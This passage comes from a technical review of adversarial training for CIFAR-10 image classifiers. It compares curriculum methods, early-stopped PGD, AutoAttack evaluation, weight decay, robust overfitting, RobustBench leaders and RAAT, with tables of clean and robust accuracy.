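| ε raised over 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 | 86.73 | 55.65 | 51.70 |

Early-stopped PGD raised clean accuracy by three to four points on ResNet-18 and by two to three on the wide network, but all six early-stopped networks lost between 1.9 and 2.8 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy under PGD(10) fell by about a point at most, so the PGD(10) results alone seem to support the survey's conclusion.

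Random variation is unlikely to explain the loss. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, but when Pang and colleagues trained a wide network five times with TRADES, the standard deviation was only 0.10 points under AutoAttack and 0.24 points on clean images.

Raising ε gradually had little effect. On the wide network, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.1 to 0.5. Raising the learning rate gradually, with the attack at full strength throughout, changed accuracy by about as much, so these small differences are not evidence that weak attacks help. Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from raising ε gradually on ResNet-18, where the lowest accuracy across five attacks rose by 1.6 points. The benefit may depend on other training settings.

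### Why PGD(10) misses the loss

PGD(10) is a lenient test here because it closely resembles the training attack. Both use the cross-entropy loss and steps of 2/255, although the test adds five random restarts. Pang and colleagues also used PGD(10) to choose which weights to keep.

AutoAttack includes attacks with a different aim. Let z_c be the network's output score for class c, and p_c the probability it gives that class. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is:

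∇L = Σ over c ≠ y of p_c · (∇z_c − ∇z_y)

PGD therefore pushes the image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to each class's probability. Suppose a network gives a picture of a bird a 40% chance of being a bird, 25% a deer, 20% a frog and 15% an aeroplane. Deer, the most likely wrong class, receives less than half of the total weight. If the directions towards the three wrong classes differ, the attack can use up its budget without reaching any of them.

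One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD instead uses the difference-of-logits ratio:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring wrong class, so the attack concentrates on making the model classify the bird as a deer. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, so extreme confidence does not weaken this attack as it can ordinary PGD.

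On the ResNet-18 baseline, accuracy was 5.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD(10). With early-stopped training, the gap was 6.1–7.2 points. So PGD(10) missed more adversarial examples on the early-stopped networks, which is a mild form of attack overfitting. Pang and colleagues did not report which of AutoAttack's four attacks found the examples that PGD(10) missed.

The loss of robustness may come from the strength of the final attack rather than the order of the attacks. Even in the last epoch, early-stopped PGD with a tolerance of two ends soon after the model's first mistake, while the baseline always takes ten steps. P-SAT, which eventually removes its cap on difficulty, roughly preserved accuracy under AutoAttack in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments.

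Early-stopped PGD still balances clean accuracy and robustness better than some methods that need less compute. Pang and colleagues also trained a wide network with free adversarial training, which reached 88.17% clean accuracy but only 45.66% under AutoAttack. The early-stopped networks had similar clean accuracy and were about four points more robust, though they trained for longer.

### How far the results apply to CAT

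Neither experiment repeats CAT's step-count curriculum. Early-stopped PGD chooses the number of steps separately for each image, and many images receive none. The other experiment gradually increases ε while keeping ten steps, and the increase ends within the first fifth of training. CAT uses the full ε from lesson 1 and, if its lessons last equally long, uses fewer than its final number of steps for seven eighths of training. The experiments also leave out batch mixing and quantization.

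The more direct evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a step-count curriculum improved clean accuracy on a small network but fell below the published baseline on a wide one. In the 2025 test in *Ignition Phase*, CAT raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points. Pang and colleagues measured the same kind of tradeoff, with networks gaining 0.8 to 2.1 points of clean accuracy for each point lost under AutoAttack.

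### Training settings that outweigh the curriculum

Pang and colleagues' main finding was that ordinary training settings can matter more than the method being tested. They trained the wide network on PGD(10) with three values of weight decay (the penalty on large weights), all of which appear in published work.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD(10) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
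| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing this one number moved accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points, more than twice the effect of early-stopped PGD, and hardly affected clean accuracy.

This weakens comparisons that copy a baseline from another paper. The dynamic and friendly training papers both took their wide-network baseline from Mądry and colleagues, who used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues' best fixed-strength network in the table scored 52.19% under AutoAttack, with 86.07% clean accuracy. Dynamic training had reached 48.70% on a similar network, with 85.03% clean accuracy, and friendly training 49.86%, with 87.00%. Both of those robust accuracies were measured under PGD(20), which is usually a weaker test. With better settings, ordinary adversarial training was therefore more robust than either curriculum had been,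 at about the same clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy can also improve without any change to the attack schedule. Batch normalization can use either statistics from the current batch or averages stored during training. Switching to the stored averages while generating adversarial examples raised clean accuracy on all six networks that Pang and colleagues tested. On the wide network, the switch raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3, while early-stopped PGD gained at least 2.2 and lost at least 2.0. Anyone who needs higher clean accuracy could therefore try this change first.

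### Robust overfitting and stopping training early

The second claimed benefit of curricula is less overfitting. Rice and colleagues studied how much robustness networks lose when they train for too long, which is a different issue from when to stop the attack on each image. They trained networks on PGD examples from several datasets and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. The table compares robust accuracy at the best epoch with the average over the last five.

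| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | End of training | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, then declined. Smoother learning rate schedules also led to overfitting, and their best epochs were less robust. Larger networks were more robust overall but still overfitted.

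Choosing the best epoch by its score on test images makes a result look slightly too good. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. On an 18-layer ResNet, stopping this way gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% at the epoch that scored best on them.

They then examined how many published improvements come from early stopping, and found that it explained the advantage of TRADES. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under PGD(20), well above the usual figure for fixed-strength training. When they continued TRADES training to the end of a standard schedule, accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training of the same wide network, stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7%.

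Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping can match the gains of almost all recent improvements to PGD training. They showed this in detail for TRADES and cited three other methods, none of which uses a curriculum. Their conclusion makes it doubtful that CAT reduces overfitting in a way that early stopping cannot, but they did not test CAT.

The team also tried to reduce overfitting by penalizing large weights in two ways, masking out a square of each image, and blending pairs of images. At the end of training, these networks had robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, below the 53.1% from stopping early. Only extra data improved on that figure. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, and stopping at the best epoch, raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

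### What a curriculum adds to early stopping

Pang and colleagues' experiment partly answers this question, because they kept the best epoch of every run, including the baseline. In that comparison, raising ε gradually added no robustness, and early-stopped PGD raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues also kept the best weights for every method, and P-SAT's gain under AutoAttack was at most one point.

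The 2018 ablation is discouraging for CAT itself, because no curriculum network matched a fixed-strength baseline near its peak until quantization was added.

The timing of robust overfitting also fits poorly with Cai and colleagues' hypothesis that the harm comes from strong attacks at the start of training. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on strong attacks from the first epoch kept improving on test images for about 100 epochs. They began to overfit only later, when a curriculum would also be using strong attacks. Weak early attacks might still lead to weights that overfit less, but showing this would require comparing how much each network's test performance drops after its best epoch.

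### The most robust networks in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known evaluation has found. The table shows its top five entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026. All five used synthetic images, made by a generative model to resemble the originals.

| Entry | Clean | Robust | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
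| The same network with a filter on its internal features | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million |
| *Robust Principles* | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million |

The second entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest on the leaderboard. It ranks second because an attack using BPDA, which gets past steps that block gradients, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Even AutoAttack can therefore overestimate the robustness of a network that processes its inputs or features in an unusual way, as CAT does by rounding.

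In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that they trained the first and third entries by attacking every image with ten PGD steps of 2/255 from start to finish. They called ten-step training common practice and cited the fourth and fifth entries among their examples. The second entry modifies a finished network. Therefore, none of the five leading results depends on raising the number of steps during training.

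Their recipe combined the TRADES loss with weight averaging, which gives the final network a running average of the weights from training. It also mixed one real image with every seven synthetic ones. The largest network trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, still reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

Two other leaderboard entries show the effect of extra data more directly. Gowal and colleagues trained the same wide architecture with and without additional images. The additional images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Both gains are larger than any curriculum in this literature has achieved in either clean or robust accuracy at this budget in a matched AutoAttack comparison on CIFAR-10.

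Larger networks also improve both clean accuracy and robustness. In Pang and colleagues' fixed-strength runs, moving from ResNet-18 to the wide network raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.7. Early-stopped PGD on ResNet-18 gives about the same clean gain without a much larger network, but it reduces robustness.

Methods that adapt the attack appear further down the list. The table compares some of them with entries for fixed-strength training. None of the methods in the table use extra data.

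| Entry | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attack settings (*LAS-AT*), largest network | 85.66% | 57.61% |
| TRADES with better settings (Pang and colleagues) | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| Friendly training | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| PGD stopped at its best epoch (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Original PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |

These networks differ in size, so small gaps between them mean little. The friendly training entry has lower clean accuracy than the 87.00% and 89.34% that wide networks reached in that method's main comparison, so it does not show that friendly training improves clean and robust accuracy at once. The leaderboard has no entry for CAT or dynamic training.

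A step schedule could still reduce the compute needed for training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, and their largest network needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Amata's rising schedule cut training time by 38% on a small network. A similar saving would be valuable at this larger scale, if the network remained as robust under AutoAttack.

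### Attacks that change what a picture shows

Bartoldson and colleagues also examined how far robust accuracy can rise. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, takes this form:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computing power is available.

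To find out why, three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy on the whole test set came to 90.46%, assuming that people would label all the other images correctly. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class, and some of these had come to show a recognizable object of another class. The study was small and its participants were not independent, but the results agree closely with the predicted ceiling.

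A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, particularly when the attack targets a very robust network. Early evidence from the same team suggests that attacks during training can do this too. The network then learns to give the old label to a picture of something else, which is a reason to limit the strongest attacks. However, the problem grows as the network becomes more robust, and a curriculum strengthens its attacks at the same time.

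### Other approaches to the accuracy trade-off

*Robust Alignment* addresses the trade-off by studying which images need a strong attack, instead of when to use one. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers identified boundary images, which a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a budget of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbation on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, barely changed robustness, but reducing it on the other images lowered robustness substantially.

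This could explain why early-stopped PGD loses robustness. An image that is still classified correctly after two steps of 2/255 but misclassified after the third is well outside the boundary group, yet friendly training with no tolerance would stop its attack at 6/255. The network then doesn't train on full-strength perturbations of images that seem to need them.

The resulting method, RAAT, uses a small, fixed perturbation for boundary images and adds a second training goal. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. The network's output on the blend should match the average of its outputs on the two versions before the attack, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

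| Dataset and network | Fixed-strength PGD | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide | 47.79% / 20.00% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

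RAAT improved accuracy under AutoAttack in all six cases, and clean accuracy fell in only one, by 0.06 points. The gains are small, but they come without the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy seen with early-stopped PGD.

The choice of summary score can hide that difference. The RAAT researchers ranked methods by both the ordinary mean of clean and robust accuracy and the harmonic mean, which penalizes a low value on either. On ResNet-18, RAAT raised the ordinary mean by 1.0 point and the harmonic mean by 1.2. Applying the same scores to Pang and colleagues' first early-stopped run shows that the ordinary mean also rose by 1.0 point, but the harmonic mean fell by 0.5. Sitawarin and colleagues judged their curricula by the sum of the two accuracies, which ranks methods in the same order as the ordinary mean and so favours large gains in clean accuracy.

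*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that uses neither method, though it still attributes the strongest widely adopted results to adversarial training and to purification, which cleans an image before classifying it. The network's artificial neurons behave like coupled oscillators, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though with lower clean accuracy than large adversarially trained networks. Because the oscillators start in random states, the team used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs, so the result can't be compared directly with the RobustBench figures.

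For small networks that use adversarial training, extra data has had a much larger effect than refinements to the method. The strongest version of RAAT, which adds weight averaging, reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% accuracy under AutoAttack on an 18-layer ResNet, the best balance among the 12 methods compared. A RobustBench entry for the same type of network, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy.
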